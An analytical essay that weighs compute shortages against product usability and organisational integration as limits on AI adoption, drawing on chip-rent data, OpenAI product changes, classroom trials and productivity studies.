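# What Slows the Spread of AI: Product and Integration Problems, or Limits on Computing and Training

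## What is the dispute, and how would one recognise a bottleneck?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, as distinct from its invention. For artificial intelligence, the technology is mostly the large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to answer questions, draft documents or write computer code on request. The best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such models can do more than most people and firms use them for, a gap that writers on AI call the capability overhang. The dispute is about what determines how fast the gap closes: the products, the organisations that would have to change, the supply of chips, or shortcomings in the models themselves.

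### Training, inference, tokens and agents

Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both need compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, and a developer can often shift chips between the two. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia is the leading maker.

Providers count and price inference in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The number of tokens a task needs can vary. Simon Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a turn towards "inference scaling", in which a model uses more computation on each task, for instance by "thinking" before it responds.

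Agents increase the compute each user needs much further. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The software around it, called the agent harness, gives it files and tools and breaks a large job into pieces the model can handle. A single instruction can set an agent working for minutes or hours, as Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), and an engineer who runs several at once can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year. Ojha estimates in *The Compute Crunch* that the same user needs 10 to 100 times as much compute with agents, but the range is so wide that it is best treated as a rough guide.

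### The claim and its rivals

The claim at issue is that if the spread of AI slows, compute will be the reason. It combines optimism about usability with pessimism about compute. On this view, AI products are awkward and fit badly into existing work, and people have not discovered what they are good for, but these problems can be fixed quickly. It also holds that chip supply, data centres and training runs need factories, power and enormous sums of money, and that nobody can speed them up much.

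This claim combines points made by different people, none of whom has endorsed all of it.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, gives the clearest statement of the usability argument. In *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, published on One Useful Thing in March 2026, he blamed a large part of the overhang on how people access the models, mostly through a chat window and usually in a free, weaker version. "That will change soon," he concluded. He did not discuss compute or say that firms would reorganise as fast as software companies can redesign interfaces.

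The statement people quote about compute comes from Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google AI Studio, a tool for building software on Google's models. On 25 February 2026 he posted on X that the compute bottleneck was "massively under appreciated" and guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. As PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026) reported, he added that in practice this would be "the rate limit on the impact AI will have in the economy/society". The daily growth he described cannot last long, because even at 1% a day the gap would grow about 38-fold in a year. His remark reflects how things felt inside Google that month, and he did not say whether the other obstacles were easy.

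Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, makes a more careful argument about training runs in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). It estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the developer's lead time, which here means the time from planning a new model to deploying it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build.

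The opposing view is that reorganising work takes years whatever the supply of chips. *5,127 Layers*, from the commentator's newsletter Digital Native, argues that people confuse "AI can now do X" with "AI will now do X", when regulation, organisational bloat and habit put the two on very different timescales. Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works* says that managers largely accept that they must redesign work, but do not know how and cannot stop running the business while they find out. Microsoft sells AI to these managers, so it has some reason to blame their processes rather than its product.

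A third view is that adoption is slow because the models still lack abilities that jobs require. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do something.

His guest, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, took a position between the camps. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. He said it is extremely easy to set up, but large enterprises still adopt it many months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan the roll-out. If there are delays even with a product this easy to use, better design will not remove all of them, which weakens the optimistic half of the claim.

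### Slower use and slower progress

"Slowdown" can mean that people use existing models less, as when a customer reaches a usage cap or a bank postpones a roll-out. It can also mean that better models arrive later, as when a developer has to wait for a data centre. A chip shortage could cause either, but evidence of one kind of slowdown is not evidence of the other. Kilpatrick was talking about AI's effect on the economy, which depends on use. Epoch AI was talking about the arrival of better models, and its lead times would be just as long if every office worker already used the current models all day.

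In the interview with Patel, Amodei described two curves, one for the capability of the models and one for their diffusion into the economy, which follows capability. How closely it follows depends on whether the third view is right that today's models lack something essential. If they are already good enough for far more work than people give them, a year's delay to the next model would slow adoption only a little, because people would still have a backlog of uses to get through. But if they do lack something essential, the same delay would hold up every use that was waiting for the next model. So anyone who says that slow training runs will slow the spread of AI is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the sceptics about current models are at least partly right.

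Training new models and serving customers also require the same chips. Epoch AI noted that, even with slower growth in their total computing stock, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share, which would leave a smaller share for customers. A developer could instead favour current customers and have less compute to train its next model. Newman expected the 2026 shortage to slow progress in capabilities somewhat but not stop it.

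### The smaller of two numbers

A binding constraint is the limit that, if somebody relaxed it slightly, would increase use now, while relaxing any other limit would not. For the use of existing models, the simplest way to picture this is:

*use = the smaller of integrated demand and serving capacity*

Serving capacity is the number of tokens that providers' machines can process in a day. Integrated demand is the number of tokens that people would use in a day, given how they work now. It equals the number of integrated users (people who have the tool connected to their data, permissions and routines) multiplied by the number of tokens each wants a day.

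In an invented example, 20 million integrated users each want 1 million tokens a day, so integrated demand is 20 trillion tokens a day. Capacity is 50 trillion, so use is 20 trillion and the remaining 30 trillion is idle. Integration is the binding constraint because another million integrated users would add 1 trillion tokens of daily use, while more chips would only add idle capacity.

If the same 20 million people start using agents and each want 5 million tokens a day, demand rises to 100 trillion tokens a day. Capacity is still 50 trillion, so half the demand goes unserved. Integrating another million users would only add to the unmet demand, while any extra chips would be used immediately. The constraint moved from integration to compute when average use passed 2.5 million tokens a day, even though the number of users stayed the same.

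| Invented example | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated users | 20 million | 20 million |
| Tokens wanted per user per day | 1 million | 5 million |
| Integrated demand per day | 20 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Serving capacity per day | 50 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Actual use per day | 20 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Idle capacity per day | 30 trillion | none |
| Unserved demand per day | none | 50 trillion |

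Demand for compute can grow much faster than the number of users. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and computing power, told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times the compute.

High prices can hide a shortage of computing capacity, because demand depends on price. If customers want 100 trillion tokens and a provider can supply only 50 trillion, it can raise its prices until they want only 50 trillion. The machines are then full, but there is no queue. If surveyed, the customers who left would say that AI is not worth the money, which sounds like a complaint about the product even though the cause is a shortage of chips.

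In practice providers hesitate to do this. They are fighting for users, as Ojha points out, so they ration in less visible ways: usage caps, dearer tiers, slower responses. Flat monthly subscriptions make caps nearly unavoidable. A customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, Heim said, and $20 a month often does not cover it. (The trade calls such a cap a rate limit, which is a different thing from Kilpatrick's "rate limit" on the whole economy.)

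The model is crude and has the same limits as a similar single-bottleneck model of the AI supply chain used in a Stanford course. Its makers call that model a "pedagogical toy" and warn that several factors can each partly constrain a real system, that training and inference face different bottlenecks, and that energy constraints vary hugely by region.

### What each view predicts

If the views differ about the world, they should predict different observations.

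| Where to look | If compute is scarce | If integration is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for AI chips | Rising, even for old chips | Flat or falling |
| Caps on customers | Tightening, and many customers reach them | Loose, or few customers reach them |
| Machines | Full | Idle |
| Licences | Firms ask for more than they can get | Firms pay for licences that staff do not use |
| Depth of use | Heavy users cut back or wait | Shallow use despite ample access |

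Missing abilities and poor integration would produce much the same signs, which is one reason the dispute continues. Telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time. If use jumps when a firm puts a better model into the same product, the obstacle was the model's ability, and if use jumps when the firm gives the same model a new interface, the obstacle was the product. Mollick expects the second result to be common, and expects people to mistake it for a large improvement in the models.

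Newman's case for scarcity in May 2026 rested on three signs from the left-hand column: tighter usage limits, a move from flat rates to charging by use, and soaring rents for the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip that should have been getting cheaper. Together they are fairly persuasive, but each can have another cause, and rents are the easiest to misread.

Chip rents can rise without any surge in the use of AI. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in November (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026) that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year, and that some analysts suspected tight credit was a cause. Their reasoning is presumably that firms unable to borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones.

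Chip rents can also fall while users still don't have enough compute. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relayed a report that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% within weeks. The explanations included more expensive financing, delays in building data centres, and American export rules that temporarily left more chips on the home market. The building delays are another form of compute shortage. Chips can't be used without powered buildings to house them, so a shortage of buildings can lower chip rents.

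Whether computing looks scarce also depends on which price one checks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that between late August and late November 2026, rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Computing would have looked scarce to a provider renting chips but plentiful to a customer buying tokens. Both price changes could have happened together if more efficient software produced more tokens per hour of chip time, or if a provider accepted a lower margin.

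### Why the constraint differs by user and by month

Totals can hide a bottleneck. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) a bank has chips for 10 units of work but knows how to give them only 2, while a start-up has 10 units of work but chips for only 2. Together they have capacity for 12 units and demand for 12, yet actual use is 4. The bank lacks integration and the start-up lacks compute, and neither can help the other unless the bank rents out its spare chips. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) describes this sort of mismatch. The 95% figure comes from an opinion article and should not carry much weight, but the same mismatch can occur when far fewer chips are idle.

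Market conditions differ even among customers renting the same chips. In November 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising, 财联社 reported. A start-up serving customers from a small cluster and a developer planning its next big model would have disagreed that week about whether compute was getting scarcer.

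Timing also causes a mismatch, because demand can shift within weeks of a popular new agent's release, while supply depends on a forecast made the year before. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a developer must decide now how much compute it will want in 2027. If it assumes revenue will grow tenfold a year and revenue grows only fivefold, it goes bankrupt. A prudent developer therefore orders less compute than its most optimistic forecast calls for, and runs short if that forecast comes true.

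Signs of a compute shortage can reverse within months, as they did in the second half of 2026. Newman had described a worsening shortage in May. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and in early December its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought that some start-ups had committed to too much capacity. SpaceX had lowered its small-cluster rents from about $15 per chip per hour to $10–12, by Parekh's account, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on some 50,000 older chips. That decision does not show that Anthropic had more compute than it wanted, since a company may drop old chips because newer ones are on the way. Rents had not collapsed either, since the B200's had fallen only about 9% since early November, after a far larger rise since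 August.

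## How quickly can AI products be made easier to use and their uses easier to find?

A shortage of chips matters only to people who have a use for AI. To have one, a person must find an AI product, learn what it is good for and get a good result from it. Companies can change their products to help with each of these steps, but some obstacles have eased within days and others have hardly changed.

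### Many users, few agents

Few potential users can still be unaware that AI products exist. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the figure of about 800 million that the company gave in January in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Google's Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 1 billion in August 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next* (2026). The ChatGPT and Gemini figures shouldn't be added together, because the two audiences must overlap and monthly counts run higher than weekly ones.

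A much smaller group has moved from asking AI questions to giving it work to do. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported from the same September event that ChatGPT Work and Codex had more than 35 million weekly users combined, equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly audience. ChatGPT Work is an agent for office tasks such as making slides and spreadsheets, and Codex is OpenAI's agent for programmers.

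Price accounts for some of that. OpenAI keeps many of the agents' features for paying customers. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers. If most of the 35 million are subscribers, agents have already reached a large share of paying users but very few of the others.

### What the sevenfold gap measures

OpenAI's January report quantified the capability overhang by comparing users with one another, because nobody can directly observe everything AI tools could do for people.

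Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model uses to reason before it responds. OpenAI found that among subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month plan, the user at the 95th percentile, whom it calls a power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Power users used almost three times as many per message, so they seem to send a bit more than twice as many messages as typical users. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user, not counting their use of Codex.

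Comparing only users on the same plan made sense, because otherwise the heavy users might have been the ones who paid for more. It also distorts the comparison between countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries, but $20 is a lot of money there, and OpenAI concedes that the people who pay it may be unusually keen users.

A bigger problem is that a sevenfold ratio is not by itself evidence of wasted potential, since people with easy questions have no reason to use more reasoning. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that the company equates the use of reasoning with productivity, and that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. OpenAI supports the link with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported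 saving more time. That could equally be because people whose work suits AI both use the features more and save more time.

Measured use of reasoning also changes when OpenAI adjusts the product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company cut the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2, then its main model, on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster replies, and made another small cut on 3 February. People on the standard setting would have been recorded as using less reasoning afterwards, even if their habits hadn't changed.

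Cruder figures in the January report are more persuasive. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search, although their employers were already paying for these features. The figures leave out employees who have a licence but never log in, so the share of all licence holders who have never tried these features must be higher. They also count anyone who tried a feature once as a user of it, which makes them a poor measure of regular use.

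Most people have found ChatGPT, but many of them don't know what it can do. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, by Fidji Simo of OpenAI, described the year ahead as being about closing that gap. The changes OpenAI has made to its product since 2025 give some idea of how fast a company can do so.

### Letting the software choose the model

Until August 2025, a ChatGPT user who wanted a reasoning model had to know that such models existed and pick one from a menu of cryptic names. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, software that sends harder questions to a reasoning model. Three days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took these figures to show how few people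 had used the menu to get a better model.

This is close to a natural experiment on usability, but an imperfect one. OpenAI changed the model and the method of choosing it on the same day, and Altman's figures cover only a few days, when many people were curious about both. OpenAI was also raising subscribers' limits on reasoning use. The Plus figure is hard to interpret because of those higher limits and because Plus users could still select the reasoning model by hand and had a new one to try.

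The interface explanation is much stronger for free users. On a typical day, more than 99% of them had not been using reasoning at all, so a better model behind a menu they rarely opened would have changed very little. The router gave them reasoning without their having to learn anything. But free users whom the router upgraded did not necessarily know it, or know what kind of question had caused it. The jump from 1% to 7% is therefore evidence about access, but it barely helps us judge whether people had discovered new uses.

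On 11 December 2025 OpenAI reversed the change, removing the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would now get the fast model unless they selected "Thinking". In its release notes, OpenAI said the reason was to maximise choice. WIRED's report, *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), cited a source familiar with the matter who said that the router had hurt the number of daily users. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question, and most consumers would not wait, even for a better answer.

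Cost may also have mattered. Reasoning is more expensive to serve, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reported that Altman had warned within days of the launch that OpenAI would have to make "capacity tradeoffs". Evidence from one anonymous source is not enough to tell how much of the decision was due to impatience and how much to limited chips.

Users do seem impatient, though. Chris Clark, chief operating officer of OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, told WIRED that 20 seconds of "thinking dots" is not very engaging, and that chatbots compete with Google, which has always put speed first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that people have learned to expect faster to mean better, and that OpenAI should have educated them instead of giving in. That may be good advice, but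 it implies that the remaining problem is users' habits, which take longer to change than a product's menus.

OpenAI has kept changing the controls since. The dates below come from its release notes and, for August 2026, from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Date | How ChatGPT settles how long to think |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | The router decides, and paying users can override it |
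| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Business and Pro users can also set the thinking time |
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go users have to ask for reasoning themselves |
| 6 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a "Think" button for free users and a slider for Plus and Pro |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking |

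The October change is the most interesting because it shortens the wait before a user has something to read. Most of the earlier changes only moved the decision about waiting back and forth between the software and the user. The October change came 14 months after OpenAI's router.

Rapid product development is generally a good reason to expect quick fixes, but it also makes some of what users have learned obsolete. Anyone who mastered the controls in the autumn of 2025 had to learn a different set a year later. Firms have had the same experience with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular job. In October 2026 OpenAI stopped many of its Enterprise customers from creating new ones and pointed them to plugins instead, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

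### Memory, files and agents

Memory removed the need for users to explain themselves again in every conversation. ChatGPT could already store selected facts about a user. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI began letting it draw on free users' recent conversations too, and from January 2026 it could more reliably find specific details in Plus and Pro subscribers' old chats.

Connectors, which link ChatGPT to a person's files and mail so that they don't have to copy and paste, went from a specialist feature to a general one in about six months. In early June 2025 they worked only inside deep research, a feature that produces long reports with citations. By mid-August, Plus subscribers could search Dropbox or Gmail from an ordinary chat. On 18 December, OpenAI opened a directory of connected apps to every logged-in user, although the features available still varied by plan and region.

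Getting permission to use OpenAI's connectors took longer than building them. In August 2025 the company still withheld many of them from Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in Enterprise accounts they stayed off until an administrator turned them on.

It is hard to tell how much either change increased use. ChatGPT's audience grew throughout, but the models were also improving, and release notes give a feature's launch date without the number of people who started using it.

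Gains in ease of use are clearer with agents. A programmer working through a chat window has to paste code in, copy the answer out, run it and paste back any error message. A harness such as Claude Code or Codex removes most of this work by letting the model open and edit the files and run the program itself. By late August 2025 Codex worked in the terminal, in popular code editors, on the web and on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI added a Mac app for supervising several agents at once.

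Codex had passed 2 million weekly users, after a fivefold rise, by the time OpenAI counted 50 million subscribers. The September figure of 35 million includes ChatGPT Work, so comparing it with the earlier 2 million does not show a 17-fold increase in the use of coding agents. OpenAI had also encouraged growth by letting free users try Codex and doubling the usage caps for Plus and Pro when the app came out. Even so, this is very fast growth for products that require people to work in a new way, and it is the optimists' best evidence.

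Programmers, however, were an easy case. They already had the tasks, were used to specifying them precisely, and could often run the result to see whether it worked. Someone planning a marketing campaign has a harder time knowing what to delegate and a much harder time knowing whether the agent did it well. The uses that gain most from agents have also spread least evenly. The January report found the widest differences between countries in coding, where people in the leading country, Singapore, sent more than three times as many messages each as people in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leaders were only 46% ahead.

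### Tools that people had and did not use

If the main obstacle were that AI products are awkward to use, people given a suitable free tool and set time to use it should use it a lot. Researchers have tried this in schools.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned students to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students used it during daily remedial maths sessions that the schools already held, and the tutor coached them without giving them the answers. The students therefore had the tool, time to use it and an obvious reason to do so.

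Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but the researchers, quoted in LA School Report, wrote that "engagement was thin". Students used the tutor infrequently and rarely had a substantive conversation with it about mathematics. Their scores rose by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread). This small gain is similar to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

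Khan Academy's founder, Khan, responded in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, where he stressed a different estimate from the study, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took part actively for a full year. The estimate may well be right about what the sessions could do for willing students, but it gives little support for the AI tutor because it covers the exercises and the tutor together. Khan had called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for any keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students did not use it that way.

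Younger children used AI even less in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), which reports two randomised trials of an AI platform for teaching literacy. Among the children who worked on their own, nearly half never used the platform, despite having session time for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The programme expected two 30-minute sessions a week, according to LA School Report. Other children had a human tutor beside them to keep them engaged, which added only one to four minutes. This suggests that a little training and encouragement may not close the gap between access and use, though results from primary-school children may not apply to adult professionals such as accountants.

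University students are a closer comparison, and the evidence is more mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that lecturers had set up for their own courses. One lecturer who had offered the tools on a voluntary basis found that students did not use them without bonus points or a course requirement. Poor quality is not a good explanation, because the tools improved learning. For weekly assignments, students already had good enough AI tools of their own, but they used the practice-exam tool "very extensively".

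People who don't use one AI tool may still use AI, because some have found another tool they like better. Some of a firm's idle licences may therefore belong to employees who prefer a different chatbot. What students would use also depended on what they already wanted, which was practice when an exam was coming.

Khanmigo withheld answers, which is good teaching but makes the product unattractive to a 12-year-old who wants to be finished. A chatbot that did the homework would presumably have attracted use easily. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that AI can extend tutoring to more students only if they use it to reason through their mistakes and not to avoid effort. Making the tutor easier to open would bring more visits, but it would not guarantee that students used it this way.

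### Which problems gave way

The problems solved within months were those where the user had already asked the software for something. The router could take effect within days because people had already typed their questions and the software only had to handle them differently. Memory and connectors also improve requests that people already make. Coding agents required users to adjust more, but they spread quickly among people who had a backlog of suitable work.

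Progress has been much slower where the user has to think of a new request, wait for a better answer or make an effort. OpenAI quickly got reasoning to 7% of free users but could not keep the arrangement for more than four months. The Tennessee students had a tutor one click away for two years, but effort was still an obstacle. Most people outside programming have yet to fully discover what AI is good for, nearly a year after Simo set that as the goal. Mollick's March 2026 prediction of "soon" looks right about interfaces but too optimistic about uses.

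Product designers are also trying to have software act before the user asks. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which does research overnight and presents suggestions in the morning. The company warned that some would be unhelpful. A year later it launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and in October 2026 it began letting them text their users unprompted. Another October feature suggests the next message a Codex user might want to send.

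If any of these works well, it could help users find uses faster, as the router helped them choose models faster, because they would no longer have to think of the request. So far OpenAI has offered them mainly to subscribers on its expensive plans, who probably need suggestions least.

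## How long does it take to fit AI into the way organisations work?

An employee who knows what to ask an AI model may still have to wait for a colleague to check the result, or for the IT department to give the model access to a database. People who expect AI to spread slowly think such delays add up to years, and their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

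*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electric power. It appeared when economists could not see why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920.

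A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and every machine took its power from the shaft through a belt. Machines had to stand near the shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then lay out a factory on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That usually required a new building, and owners did not want to abandon old ones that still worked. By David's estimate, the growth in electric motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

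Cheap power from large central stations also came late, so supply was part of the delay even in this classic case of slow reorganisation.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official statistics can understate productivity while firms are adapting to a major new technology. A firm that adopts one also has to invest in training staff, tidying its data and working out new routines. Statisticians count the wages it pays for this work as an input but do not count the new routines as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the routines help to produce goods that statisticians do count, but the routines are not counted as an input, so measured productivity rises by more than it should. On a graph, the dip followed by the climb looks like a J.

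Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. The firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its routines, output drops to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the new routines are worth the 10 units it gave up. The next year the 10 workers return to their old jobs and the better routines lift output to 104. The 4 extra units seem to come from nothing, but they are the return on the earlier investment. The three economists estimated that correcting for this effect in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017.

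In this account the early loss is largely an accounting error, but *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that some of it is real. In Census Bureau data on American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021, productivity fell at first in firms that adopted AI, while unfinished goods piled up and the firms bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through this grew faster on average. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that established firms face the most friction. The data predate ChatGPT, so the length of the dip may be different for chatbots and agents.

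*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of factories used some AI in 2021. These were mostly larger factories with structured management and recent systems such as cloud computing. Good past performance did not make a factory more likely to adopt AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the historical argument to today's models in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption and diffusion, which require people, firms and laws to change. They argue that faster invention does not speed up the later steps much, because institutions change at their own pace. They expect the process to take decades, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous, because firms there have to gather evidence from real use before they can rely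 on a system.

The analogy with electrification is the weak point. Electrification took 40 years largely because it required new buildings, and installing an agent does not. The comparison works much better for jobs and routines, and we can now measure how long those take to change.

### One slow stage can hold back the whole

Suppose a software project takes ten weeks, of which coding takes four. The other six go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes coding three times faster, coding takes 1.33 weeks and the project takes 7.33:

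*speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 1.36*

Even if coding took no time, the project would still last six weeks, which limits the speed-up to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If coding were three times faster, the team would still have to cut the other six weeks of work to about 3.7 to finish in half the original time. With the same faster coding, if the extra code added a week of reviewing, the overall speed-up would be only 1.2.

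For a whole firm, the calculation can be too optimistic. If the testers are separate staff who are already busy, faster coding only lengthens their queue, and the firm releases no more software in a year than before. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it holds the other stages fixed when faster coding can shorten them. For example, a team can build a rough version in an afternoon instead of arguing about the specification for a fortnight.

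*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain in coding from AI tools carries through to released software. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and the AI tools they used. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

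The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, like one driver per car. A value of 0.25 is fairly close to that, so adding AI without adding human effort soon stops helping.

The contrast between 180% and 30% is a little unfair, though. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. The 30% should probably be compared with the 140% instead. Agents may also save their work more often than people do, which would inflate the count of commits. Correcting for both problems would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

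Customer demand is another limit. Across four app stores, the number of new apps rose but downloads and reviews did not. Even if a firm fixed its reviewing and testing immediately, it would still have to find people who wanted its app.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A longer backlog isn't a problem for scientists who can tell which ideas are worth testing. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, doubt that people can do this, at least in product development. They argue on theoretical grounds, without new data, that evaluators with too many ideas to assess fall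 back on rules of thumb that count against original ones.

### A company with no limit on tokens

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company did not cap tokens or the number of employees with access, so rationed compute is a poor explanation for any delay.

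The company took ten months to reach its target. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the increase came from something else that affected the whole company at once, which could include better models.

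Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Some heavy users may just have had a lot to do, but the pattern suggests that buying the tool takes less time than getting most of the benefit from it.

The target does not seem to have led developers to split their work into trivial pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not increase.

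The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
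| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The steady rate of reversals is reassuring, but a team that reads less of its code may take longer to notice changes it should undo.

Old code limited the gains from AI more than staff inexperience did. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Junior and senior engineers gained by broadly similar amounts.

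He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable site and its results as an upper bound. Ten months is therefore closer to the fastest time one can expect than to the typical time, and it is far shorter than 40 years.

### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

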